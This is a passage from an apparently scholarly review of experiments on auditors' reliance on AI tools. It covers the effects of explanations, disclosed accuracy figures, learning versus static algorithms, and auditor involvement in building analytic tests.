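However, managers could agree with the reasons without elaboration. All five pointed towards a larger reserve, and a manager could have found them persuasive after a quick read. Managers also rated their agreement only after choosing an adjustment, so some may have made the rating fit the choice.

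Among managers who received the specific memo, those who thought people had written it rated its assumptions as significantly more subjective than those who thought a system had (5.63 against 4.29), even though the reasons were word for word the same. Commerford and Holman take this as a sign that managers became more critical of human specialists. It also suggests that the memo's supposed source still affected how managers read it, which counts against the claim that detail made the source irrelevant.

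A stronger test would vary the quality of the reasons. If detail makes people think, they should respond more to good arguments and less to bad ones. *How Do Auditors Weight Informal Contrary Advice?*, an auditing experiment, varied how well a colleague's advice was justified. When the advice came from a colleague with weaker social ties to them, non-specialist auditors gave it more weight if it was better justified. When it came from a closer colleague, they gave it heavy weight however poor the justification, so auditors can rely on the source of advice even when they are given reasons.

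Researchers could run the same test with an AI system by including a flawed version of the insurance memo, such as one with outdated travel figures. Without a flawed version, even a clear increase in the system groups would have shown only that reliance rose, not whether that reliance was justified.

### What explanations do outside auditing

Other fields have tested explanations on far more people, mostly in short tasks with a right answer. Haag's meta-analysis pooled 33 studies that measured how often people chose correctly between two options.

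Most of the benefit of AI advice with an explanation seems to come from the advice. People who received both did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). If people's accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points around the average, the explanation added less than one point.

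Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The advantage over AI advice alone was 0.28 in the studies at high risk and 0.05 in those at low risk, which could be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The kind of explanation made no significant difference either (p = 0.49). Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 and examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. Haag suggests that a kind of explanation may suit some tasks and not others. For instance, a counterfactual might help someone explore what drives a score but only slow down someone who has to classify cases quickly.

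Explanations can make people rely more on both right and wrong outputs while barely changing overall accuracy. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments and found signs of this. In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists read breast scans with heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Overall, the groups with and without heatmaps did not differ significantly.

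Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Several experiments in their review fit this conclusion. In one, explanations raised trust in the AI without improving diagnoses. In another, explanations made people more confident but did not correct a misleading first impression of the system.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues used an online experiment to try to show how this happens. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Everyone gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and could then switch. The AI was 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half of its answers in the experiment were wrong. About half the participants also saw Shapley-based feature attributions. The researchers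 counted harmful switches, from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it transparent also tended to think it competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. With both beliefs held constant, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Overall, they relied on the AI more but no more selectively, since the association between transparency and switching was positive and almost equal for harmful switches (0.173) and helpful ones (0.174).

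This account of how an explanation could backfire is plausible, but the experiment supports only its first step. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they only measured how transparent and competent people thought the AI was, in a survey after the task. People who had already switched often may have rated the AI highly to match. The explanation also barely changed behaviour. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars and less than 0.1 more helpful ones, and chance could explain either difference. The AI in the experiment was also wrong half the time, which is far worse than any tool an audit firm would approve.

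The amount of information in an explanation also matters. In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025), people forecast sales with advice from a product manager and from a data scientist who used an algorithm. One of the two experiments compared three levels of information about how the algorithm worked. Reliance on the algorithm increased with more information, but only up to a point. Three levels are too few to show how much information a firm should provide.

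Pinzger's explanation is that too much information can overwhelm people. In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations added to people's mental load, and very simple ones left them most vulnerable to wrong recommendations. The two findings concern different outcomes, however. Pinzger measured how much weight people gave the algorithm, and the level of detail that produces the most reliance need not produce the best decisions.

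### Why detail can have opposite effects

Detail increases scrutiny when the auditor can check it against something else. The auditor who knows about the ledger's faulty clock can reject the flag because the attribution mentions the posting time. A manager reading the specific insurance memo could object that more air passengers do not necessarily mean more car accidents. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which giving non-experts knowledge about the subject made them rely less on an AI's wrong predictions. Commerford and Holman cite earlier research in which details about a proposal invited criticism and made it less persuasive. The same may have happened with their human specialists, if the drop in that group is real.

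Detail in an explanation is more likely to increase auditors' acceptance of an estimate when they have nothing to check the detail against. Many auditors are in this position with complicated valuations, which is why firms employ specialists. A memo that lists only reasons in favour of the estimate increases acceptance further, because auditors have to think of the objections themselves.

In an audit, detail could also lead managers to propose larger adjustments without changing what they believe. They may have to defend the correction to the client, which is easier with five reasons than with a bare figure. Pinzger makes the related point that knowing how an algorithm works can make it easier to justify using it. Commerford and Holman did not ask managers what they privately thought the reserve should be, so their data can't show whether managers changed their minds or just had a better-prepared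 argument.

Detail may also change nothing, even when people read and understand it. Some readers may become more critical while others become more trusting, leaving the average unchanged. Or the auditor's reluctance may have nothing to do with understanding the tool. *Coping with changing skill requirements* identifies a threat to experienced auditors' professional identity. Its researchers write in an article from the Illinois CPA Society (2026) that they had instead expected these auditors to resist AI-supported advice partly because they could not see how it worked. Explaining the algorithm would not remove the threat to their identity.

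Nobody has yet reported an audit experiment that varies both the explanation and whether the output is right. *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection* (Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, 2026) describes a similar planned experiment, which will vary whether a fraud-detection tool explains its outputs and whether its accuracy is high or low. The experiment will measure trust in the tool, however, so it will not show whether explanations help people decide which outputs to follow.

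## Telling auditors how accurate the tool is and how it learns

A firm that tests a tool before approving it can tell auditors in a sentence or two how the tool performed. How auditors interpret the results depends heavily on which figures the firm reports.

### What a firm can disclose

Suppose a client's ledger has 100,000 entries, of which 100 are misstated, and a tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and 1% of the other 99,900. The tool then flags 90 + 999 = 1,089 entries, of which only about 8% are misstated.

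This tool classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 entries correctly, so the firm could truthfully call it 99% accurate. A tool that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same ledger, but an auditor who hears the 99% figure might take every flag as near-proof of a misstatement.

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (90 + 98,901) / 100,000 | 99% |
| Misstated entries that the tool flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
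| Sound entries that the tool flags | 999 / 99,900 | 1% |
| Flags that mark a misstatement | 90 / 1,089 | 8% |
| Unflagged entries that are misstated | 10 / 98,911 | 0.01% |

An auditor looking at a flag needs to know what share of flags are right, but one who plans to skip the unflagged entries needs to know how many misstatements the tool misses. Here it misses ten, and a single large one could be material.

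The tool is still useful despite the 8% figure, because a flagged entry is about 80 times as likely to be misstated as one picked at random. Auditors rely on this tool appropriately when they investigate the flagged entries before deciding whether they are wrong.

All these rates are the same for every flag, so they don't help auditors tell right flags from wrong ones. In terms of signal detection theory, they can help auditors put their cutoff in the right place but can't raise sensitivity. A confidence score for each output can raise sensitivity, because it shows which flags are more likely to be right. Suppose the tool marks 100 of its flags as high-confidence, and 60 of those are misstatements, while the other 989 flags contain 30. An auditor who sees the scores knows that the chance of a misstatement is 60% in the high-confidence group and 3% in the rest. This works only if the scores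 are calibrated, so that about 60% of the flags with a stated 60% chance turn out to be misstatements.

A firm can also disclose the quality of the data, including whether the cases the tool learned from resemble the client's. It can also disclose whether the model updates. Both affect whether past accuracy will last. A static algorithm applies the same rules until someone replaces it, while a learning algorithm changes its rules as new data arrive.

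### Reporting a good record

The most direct evidence on accuracy information in accounting comes from *Through the Looking Glass*, Watson's (2024) doctoral dissertation at the University of South Florida. It tested whether information about an AI tool's past reliability or about its process would reduce auditors' algorithm aversion. Participants relied more on the tool when they knew how reliable it had been. Information about its process had no significant effect, which Watson attributes to low statistical power.

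Watson concludes that firms can raise auditors' reliance primarily by providing reliability information. The results support giving auditors this information if the aim is more reliance, but they don't show that it works better than an explanation. Because the study had low statistical power, an explanation could have had a similar effect without reaching significance. Watson's further analyses suggest that transparency might work partly by making people more confident in the AI and more impressed by its evidence. The dissertation's abstract gives the direction of the main effect but not its size.

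Aghazadeh and colleagues give figures in a paper about managers' decisions, but their participants were 410 members of the public recruited online, not auditors or managers. Participants were asked to imagine they owned a house and estimate its value. Some needed the value to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. Others needed it for a loan application that a lender would examine, which they call a reporting decision. After giving a first estimate, each person saw a lower one from either an algorithm or an estate agent. Half also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price.

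| Adviser and decision | No accuracy figure | 90% accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

*Mean weight of advice.*

For the decision to sell, the accuracy figure raised reliance on both advisers by similar amounts. For the loan application, it raised reliance on the agent but not on the algorithm, and that difference is fairly well supported (F(1,194) = 6.24, p = 0.01). The evidence that the figure's effect on reliance on the algorithm depended on the type of decision is weaker (one-tailed p = 0.06, or about 0.12 two-tailed).

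Aghazadeh and colleagues think people who expect to justify their decision examine an accuracy figure more critically and notice that 90% accuracy means one error in ten. They think people hold those errors against an algorithm more than against a person. Consistent with this, the figure made the agent seem more credible in the loan condition, and people who found the agent more credible relied on the agent more. The researchers found no such pattern for the algorithm.

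Another possibility is that reliance on the algorithm was already so high in the loan condition that it had little room to rise. A supplementary experiment with 101 people suggests why it might have started high. Of those told to give the lender an objective estimate, 54% chose the algorithm as their adviser, compared with 37% of those told to give an accurate one. But reliance on the agent reached 0.79, so reliance on the algorithm still had some room to rise above 0.72.

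An auditor's judgment is more like the loan application than the sale, because other people will review it. If the house result carried over, giving auditors an accuracy figure would do little to raise their reliance on an algorithm, but Watson found otherwise. The results might differ because the participants differed in how much they relied on algorithms to begin with. The seniors in the Heartland case proposed only 40% of the supported adjustment when the AI system contradicted a structured client process. People who start out that averse to an algorithm have more room to increase their reliance when they learn it is accurate than people who already give it a weight of 0.72.

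The house experiment can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate. The researchers set the advice at 6% below each person's first estimate, so the stated 90% accuracy was unrelated to the quality of the advice. People may also respond to any high figure in much the same way. In a pilot study, reliance did not differ significantly between advisers with stated accuracies of 90% and 99% (p = 0.85), although an adviser with 90% accuracy would make ten times as many errors.

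### Describing the tool as one that learns

Firms can also tell auditors how a tool responds to new data. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2025) found that auditors prefer learning algorithms to static ones when uncertainty is high, even though a static algorithm's consistent behaviour is easier to document and defend. Gies College of Business summarised this result, and an earlier version of the article (Ulla and Commerford, 2023) reports the same main findings with full figures.

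The first experiment used 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years of experience. Each judged the value of a drilling patent owned by a fictional oil and gas company. The company had already reduced the patent's value by $13.2 million. The audit firm's system, E-Val, predicted slower growth in the patent's revenue, which implied a further reduction of $10.5 million.

Some auditors read that E-Val used learning algorithms, which could discover new predictors and change the weights on old ones, while others read that its algorithms were fixed. Both groups read that the firm had tested the system and approved it as audit evidence, but neither description gave an accuracy rate. The researchers varied uncertainty with four forecasts of natural gas prices, which either diverged and swung widely or followed a steadier path. The average forecast for each year was the same in both versions.

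| Description of E-Val | Lower uncertainty | Higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | $5.74m (22 auditors) | $6.59m (26 auditors) |
| Static | $6.73m (26 auditors) | $4.97m (26 auditors) |

*Mean proposed adjustment, adjusted for how closely auditors followed gas prices.*

When uncertainty was high, auditors proposed $1.62 million more if they thought the system could learn. When uncertainty was low, they proposed $0.99 million less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both levels, describing the system as learning rather than static made almost no difference ($6.16 million versus $5.85 million).

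The evidence from the auditors alone is modest. The interaction between description and uncertainty has a one-tailed p of 0.04 (about 0.09 two-tailed), and the $1.62 million difference has a one-tailed p of 0.06 (about 0.12 two-tailed). The researchers also excluded 22 people who spent more than 15 minutes on a single screen.

A second experiment supports the finding. Its 145 participants, who had business degrees and were recruited online, played a company manager and estimated the patent's value. They then saw an E-Val estimate 20% below their own. Under high uncertainty, the mean weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning system and 0.63 for the static one (one-tailed p = 0.02). Under low uncertainty, the figures were 0.62 and 0.64.

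In both experiments, participants facing high uncertainty relied more on the learning system than on the static one, but the gap arose differently. Among auditors, uncertainty seemed to lower reliance on the static system and left reliance on the learning system roughly unchanged. Among the online participants, it raised reliance on the learning system and did not change reliance on the static one. Ulla and Commerford suggest that people who had made their own estimate felt some ownership of it and deferred to the algorithm only when it seemed especially suited to the task.

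It isn't clear which group relied on E-Val more appropriately. A learning algorithm has an advantage if it has already learned from relevant new data. But the auditors had to value the patent at the time, and a system's ability to revise its forecast next year doesn't make this year's forecast right. A learning system can also pick up misleading patterns, and its rules may have changed since the firm last tested it. The auditors had no information about whether any of this applied to E-Val.

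In the Gies College of Business article, Ulla advises firms that how they describe a system's capabilities can significantly influence how much people rely on it. This is useful to a firm whose auditors discount a sound tool, but a flattering description could also lead auditors to rely more on a poor one.

### Disclosing a bad record

None of these accounting studies tests whether people rely less on a tool when they learn that it performs poorly. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) does test this, but not with auditors.

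Their 545 online participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each participant guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, saw an AI's guess for each, and could switch to it. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so the least accurate AI did worse than chance. About half the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

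| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy not disclosed | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

*Share of transcripts on which people switched to the AI's guess.*

People relied on all three AIs about equally without the accuracy figure. Seeing it made them rely significantly less on the two weaker AIs but barely changed their reliance on the best one, probably because they had expected about 60% accuracy from whichever AI they saw and changed their behaviour only when the figure was lower than that.

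This suggests that the same disclosure could have opposite effects on two audit teams. A stated accuracy of 80% should lead auditors who expected 60% to rely on the tool more and those who expected 95% to rely on it less. Unless researchers ask auditors what they expected, they can't use an experiment's results to predict which effect the disclosure will have at another firm.

The evidence that disclosure improved people's final answers is weaker than the evidence that it changed their reliance. The 20%-accurate AI lowered people's accuracy by five percentage points without disclosure, but their accuracy did not fall with disclosure. However, the two groups ended at almost the same accuracy, 26% for the uninformed group and 25% for the informed group. The published changes imply that the uninformed group began at about 31% and the informed group at about 25%, so the uninformed group had more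 right answers to lose. Disclosure may well have prevented some harmful switches, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the final scores were so similar.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a disclosed accuracy figure is unreliable. 330 people made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision alone or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor.

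Some participants saw an accuracy label for each system. Every system with a low label was poor, but a third of the poor systems had a high label. These systems had done well in testing but did not do as well on new cases because their training data was weak.

The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they led people to avoid poor systems. As a result, people made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten when three systems were poor and 0.8 more when six were. With nine poor systems, the gain was only about 0.3 and could have been due to chance. In that case, three of the four systems with a high label were poor, so a person who picked one of the four at random would have been right only about 34% of the time, even though the label showed about 90%.

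A further group of 30 people faced nine poor systems and one good one, but saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people with no information. The better information improved their choice of system, but they still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, so much of their under-reliance remained. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

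Audit firms usually choose the tool, so the benefit that Erlei and colleagues found, avoiding bad systems, would go mainly to the people who approve tools. An auditor with a single approved tool has to decide which of its outputs to follow, and a label for the whole system can't help with that. Confidence scores could help, but people may struggle to use them. Erlei and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI assistance improved radiologists' decisions when the AI's signal was certain, but radiologists failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain.

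### When a general figure misleads about the client

A tool's overall accuracy can be about the same at two clients even though its flags are right far more often at one than at the other. Suppose the tool from the ledger example still catches 90% of misstatements and wrongly flags 1% of sound entries. Its overall accuracy is about 99% both at a client with 1,000 misstated entries out of 100,000 and at a client with only ten. But about 48% of its flags are right at the first client, compared with fewer than 1% at the second.

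An average can also hide poor performance on the entries that matter most. Suppose a tool classifies 98% of routine entries correctly but only 60% of entries that staff post by hand. If manual entries make up 5% of the ledger, overall accuracy is still 96%. Yet auditors often give manual entries special attention because staff can use them to get around the usual controls.

The client may also differ from the cases in the firm's tests. A tool trained on data from retailers may do badly on a bank, and a client's records may lack fields that the tool needs. The data-quality indicator in the delegation experiment was meant to expose this problem. A firm could report which industries and accounting systems its tests covered, so that an engagement team could see whether its client resembles the cases tested.

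For complex estimates, "accurate" needs a definition. In the house experiment, it meant within $5,000 of the sale price. An estimate that is usually within 5% of the outcome may not help a team whose materiality threshold is 2%. A forecast of a patent's revenue over ten years can't be fully checked until the ten years are over, so a tool's track record must come from older patents under different conditions.

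Accuracy figures also go out of date. A static tool can lose accuracy when the economy changes, and an old test of a learning tool may have measured rules that the tool no longer uses. Ulla and Commerford faced a version of this problem when natural gas prices began to rise rapidly in the summer of 2021, while they were still collecting responses to a case built on gas-price forecasts. An accuracy figure needs at least a date and, for a learning tool, a statement of what has changed since the test.

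An engagement team can partly check the figure on its own client. If it investigates a random 100 of the 1,089 flags and finds eight misstatements, the true share of flags that are correct is probably between about 4% and 15%. That is enough to correct the impression that a flag from a "99% accurate" tool is almost always right. Missed misstatements are much harder to measure. If there are ten among the 98,911 unflagged entries, the team would have to check almost 10,000 entries to expect to find one. It could instead plant known errors in a copy of the ledger and count how many the tool catches, but the result would cover only the kinds of error the team thought to plant.

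## Letting auditors supply inputs or help build the test

Auditors usually receive explanations and accuracy figures after someone else has finished the tool. Firms could instead involve auditors in making it, for example by letting them choose which data go into an estimate, adjust the result, or build the whole test.

Involving auditors in this way could help in two ways. Their knowledge of the client might improve the output, and they might give more weight to an output they helped produce, even if it is no better than before. The two experiments described in detail below held the output fixed, so they tested only the effect on how auditors respond to it.

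### From involvement to reliance

The idea owes much to Dietvorst and colleagues, who had studied algorithm aversion in 2015. In 2018 they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A slight change cannot correct much of a forecast's error, so people may value having some control more than the correction.

*Control Issues*, by Commerford, Eilifsen, Hatfield, Holmstrom and Kinserdal, examines how providing input affects auditors' reliance on AI. The Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) lists it in its *Publications* as a 2024 article in *Contemporary Accounting Research*.

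Researchers usually link control to reliance through psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own. According to the theory, this feeling can come from controlling a thing, knowing it closely, or putting time and effort into it. Building a house likely involves all three, but a person can also come to know a house well just by studying it.

Papers differ on how a sense of ownership affects auditors. Holmstrom (2021), in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, argues that people judge their own things more favourably because those things reflect on them, so auditors would give more weight to an estimate they regard as their own. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023), in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, argue that people feel responsible for what they own, so auditors would take more care over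 anything their test reveals.

Both accounts predict that auditors will make more use of the output when the test is sound. If the test is faulty, the predictions could conflict, because a favourable view of the test would discourage auditors from looking for the fault, whereas a sense of responsibility might encourage them to look.

### Choosing an input to an estimate

Holmstrom's participants were 161 auditors from two Big 4 firms, most of them first-year seniors. A hypothetical client sold products under warranty and had to estimate the cost of future claims. The auditors produced an independent estimate that was materially higher than the client's, then rated how likely the client's figure was to be materially misstated on an 11-point scale. A higher rating meant more reliance on the independent estimate.

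Some auditors chose which product characteristics the calculation should account for and briefly explained their choice. The others read that their team had already chosen the characteristics. Holmstrom also varied how much of the method the auditors could see. The opaque version used a predictive model in a data analytics tool and showed only the inputs and the result. The visible version used Excel and showed the whole calculation.

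The experiment ran on paper. Auditors who had made a choice opened the matching sealed envelope, which contained the estimate. The dollar figure was the same whatever they chose, so their input could change how they felt about the estimate but not its quality.

Choosing the input made auditors feel more control over the estimate (p < 0.001) and somewhat more ownership of it (one-tailed p = 0.03, or about 0.06 two-tailed), but it did not make them rely on the estimate more. The average reliance rating was 5.29 among those who chose and 5.60 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Opacity made no clear difference either.

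The predicted pattern appeared only when Holmstrom divided the auditors by how familiar they were with product warranties.

| Method and familiarity with warranties | Team chose the input | Auditor chose the input |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque, more familiar | 4.08 (12 auditors) | 5.38 (16 auditors) |
| Opaque, less familiar | 6.48 (23 auditors) | 5.22 (23 auditors) |
| Visible, more familiar | 5.69 (16 auditors) | 5.35 (17 auditors) |
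| Visible, less familiar | 5.46 (26 auditors) | 5.26 (19 auditors) |

*Mean rated likelihood that the client's figure was materially misstated.*

When auditors could see the calculation, choosing an input barely affected their reliance on the model. When the model was opaque, choosing an input seemed to raise reliance among auditors who knew about warranties and lower it among those who did not (F(1,70) = 5.32, p = 0.02 for the difference between the two effects). Neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, with p = 0.12 for the increase and about 0.09, as implied by the published averages, for the decrease.

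Holmstrom suggests that auditors who understood warranties knew enough to doubt a figure they could not trace, and that a sense of ownership overcame this doubt. Auditors who did not understand warranties may have accepted such a figure without question unless they had helped produce it. On this reading, involvement corrects under-reliance in the first group and over-reliance in the second, which would be valuable if it held up.

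The experiment can't establish that, because the auditors never saw a poor estimate they should have rejected. Ownership also explains only half the pattern, since it should not make anyone rely less on an estimate. A simpler possibility is that writing down a reason for the choice made the less familiar auditors think harder. The evidence for a difference by familiarity is also weak, because the test of whether familiarity changed the combined effect of opacity and ownership has p = 0.085, and the lowest average in the table comes from only 12 people.

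### Building the charts or inheriting them

Li and colleagues studied a fuller kind of involvement among 173 Dutch auditors with an average of 4.5 years of experience. The auditors had to judge whether the reported sales of Ruiter, a sporting goods business, were reasonable. Sales had grown in line with the budget, the industry and earlier years, but non-financial measures, such as the number of customers, had fallen sharply. This mismatch was a red flag for fraud, because a business that is losing customers does not usually sell more.

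The ADA in this case was a set of five charts, one of which showed the mismatch. The researchers compared four groups:

- 35 auditors "developed" the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent 20 hours on the work, and drew one chart in Excel. That chart did not contain the red flag.
- 34 auditors inherited the charts from Sam, another senior on the team.
- 70 auditors inherited the charts with a memo in which Sam listed the data, the charts and the hours spent on them.
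- 34 auditors had the underlying data but no charts.

Everyone with charts ended up with the same five charts, including the auditors who had drawn one themselves. All the auditors knew the work was about to go over budget, which made extra testing costly. Each auditor formed an expectation for sales, compared it with the recorded figure, and said whether they would do more testing and what they would tell their manager.

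| Group | Wanted more testing | Raised the red flag | Noticed the red flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% | 31% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% | 29% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% | 46% |

Auditors counted as raising the red flag if they wrote that they would investigate the non-financial measures, ask management about them or tell their manager. The last column comes from a separate question after the task, so it does not match the middle column exactly.

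The 54% figure is easy to misread because NC State's press release, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, says these auditors both asked for more work and went to their boss or to management. The working paper measures the two separately. More than half of the developers wanted further testing of some kind, but only 37% raised the red flag with anyone or proposed to investigate it, and 20% planned to test the suspicious measures or ask management about them.

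Developing the charts increased the demand for more testing by 28 points (two-tailed p = 0.02), although with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 50 points. The evidence that developing the charts led more auditors to raise the red flag is weaker (one-tailed p = 0.07, two-tailed p = 0.13).

Developers noticed the red flag about as often as inheritors did, so involvement probably changed what auditors did with the charts rather than what they saw in them. This fits the idea that auditors who feel they own the charts feel responsible for following up. Developers rated their ownership of the charts at 4.74 out of 10, against 3.63 for inheritors (p = 0.06), and auditors who felt more ownership were more likely to want further testing. However, auditors gave these ratings after the task, so their decisions may have shaped the ratings.

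The results for the group without charts are harder to explain by ownership. These auditors had no ADA to feel responsible for, yet 53% of them raised the red flag, significantly more than the 21% of those who inherited the charts (p < 0.01). They also spent about 12.6 minutes on the data, compared with 8.9 minutes for the developers, and opened the underlying figures more often. Perhaps working through the figures prompts auditors to act, and ready-made charts let them skip that step. Li and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, that auditors who develop an ADA can be as skeptical as those without one in less time. The developers raised the flag less often than the group without charts. That difference could be due to chance, but the groups are too small to show that the two rates are equal.

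Inheriting the charts reduced skeptical action only among auditors with more experience of data visualisations. Similarly, choosing an input raised reliance only among the more knowledgeable auditors in Holmstrom's study. If this pattern is real, involvement may be least helpful to the junior staff who perform many of the routine tests. Both findings come from subgroups of small samples, so they need to be replicated before a firm acts on them.

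### What the memo changed

A firm can't ask every auditor to build every test. Participants said 38% of the analytics they used came from other people, and Li and colleagues expect that share to grow as firms move the work to central teams. A memo is an easier alternative. Sam's memo recorded how a test was developed, whereas the specialist's memo in the insurance case gave arguments for a particular estimate.

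The memo's effect depends on the measure. The share of auditors who wanted more testing was 34% with the memo and 26% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.21, or 0.42 two-tailed). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 26. An experiment would need about 540 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point effect.

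The share who raised the red flag rose from 21% to 47%, a much stronger result (two-tailed p = 0.01, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 44 points). The working paper therefore calls its prediction about the memo "partially supported". The press release bases its case for memos on the 34% figure, the weaker of the two results. The abstract of the journal version, *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2026), states that the memo mitigates the effect of inheriting an ADA. In the working paper's data, that holds for raising the flag but not for further testing.

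The memo group also combined two treatments. Some auditors simply read the memo, while others tried to imagine the stress and uncertainty Sam had felt while they read it. Li and colleagues merged the two groups because their actions did not differ.

It is less clear why the memo worked. Li and colleagues expected it to create ownership by giving auditors close knowledge of the test. But in the working paper, auditors with the memo did not feel more ownership than those without it, and the estimated effect was slightly negative. The researchers then looked at empathy, on the theory that some readers can share the feelings of the person who did the work. The memo raised the share who flagged the problem from 11% to 55% among auditors with above-average empathy, but only from 33% to 38% among the rest. The 11% appears to be two people out of 19, so a few different answers would have changed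 these results considerably. The journal abstract nonetheless attributes the effects to ownership.

The memo may also have shown auditors where to look. It mentioned non-financial measures twice, once in the list of data and once in the title of the chart that contained the red flag. The instructions for auditors who inherited the charts without a memo included neither mention. With the memo, 46% noticed the red flag and almost the same share raised it, while 29% noticed it without the memo (p = 0.12). However, the developers read the same list and noticed the red flag no more often than the inheritors, which is evidence against this explanation. Researchers could settle the question by testing the description of the effort and the list of charts in separate memos.

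Auditors' memories of the memo were also unreliable. Among those who inherited the charts without a memo and correctly recalled that Sam had made them, 55% said Sam had also provided a memo. Li and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of material in the case. The two groups' experiences still differed, since auditors with the memo spent an average of 129 seconds on that page and those without it spent 40.

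### Acting on a test and questioning it

An auditor who raises the red flag is acting on what is in the charts. Questioning the charts means asking whether the data are complete and come from the right source, and whether the charts leave out something important. An auditor can do just one of these two tasks carefully.

Li and colleagues measured only how auditors acted on what the charts showed. Every chart was sound and the red flag deserved attention, so more follow-up meant less under-reliance. The experiment included no harmless anomaly that auditors should have dismissed after a quick look, and no faulty chart that they should have rejected. Developers may have become better at recognising what deserved attention, or just more willing to do extra work on anything.

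Auditors might defend a faulty test because they helped create it. If people judge their own work favourably, an auditor who chose the data will be slow to see that the choice was bad, and admitting it to a manager would be embarrassing. But the person who built a test also knows its weak points, while someone who is given a finished chart may not know which figures were left out.

The nearest evidence is that developers, inheritors and auditors with the memo reported about equal confidence that the charts were reliable (p = 0.61). This is mildly reassuring, because it gives no sign that involvement inflated trust. But the charts had no faults to overlook, and the developers had not really chosen what went into them.

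But they had written down what they would have chosen. Of the 35 developers, 83% mentioned data from earlier years and 74% mentioned industry data, but only 11 (31%) mentioned non-financial measures. Everyone then received the complete set of charts. If the developers had followed their own notes instead, most would have built a test that could not show the red flag.

If only those 11 auditors had ended up with the revealing chart and 37% of them had raised the flag, that would be about four of the 35, or 12%, compared with 21% of the auditors who inherited the complete set. This rough estimate may be too low, because the auditors wrote brief notes rather than a finished plan, and a real team would have guidance and a manager's review. Auditors who think of non-financial measures may also be better than average at spotting a problem in them. Still, a firm that asks auditors to build their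 own tests could improve follow-up but lose more through gaps in the tests.

To find out whether auditors defend bad tests they helped build, researchers would need to give both flawed and sound charts to auditors who helped build them and to auditors who inherited them. The flaw would have to result from the builders' own decisions. Otherwise, they could acknowledge it without admitting a mistake. Neither Holmstrom nor Li and colleagues ran such an experiment, and no other audit researchers appear to have.

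One compromise is for a central team to build the test and the engagement team to supply the inputs. Holmstrom points out that engagement teams know more than specialists about the client's circumstances, so the inputs they choose could improve the output as well as make it more familiar. Working with specialists may have a drawback, though. *The Human Factor in the Audit Technology Transformation*, a dissertation that includes the study of inherited charts, also found that superiors relied less on an auditor's analytics work if that auditor had previously sought advice from analytics specialists.

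The auditors' inputs would also have to affect the result. Auditors in Holmstrom's study felt more in control of an estimate even though their choice could not change it. A firm could produce the same feeling by offering options that have little effect on the result, but any extra reliance would then be unrelated to whether the tool was right.

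## Accountability, review, inspection and incentives

Auditors know that others will read their work and may ask them to defend it. This can make them check a tool's output more carefully, but it can also push them toward whatever is easiest to defend. That may mean following the tool or avoiding it, depending on what they think the reader prefers.

### Who judges the work, and on what basis

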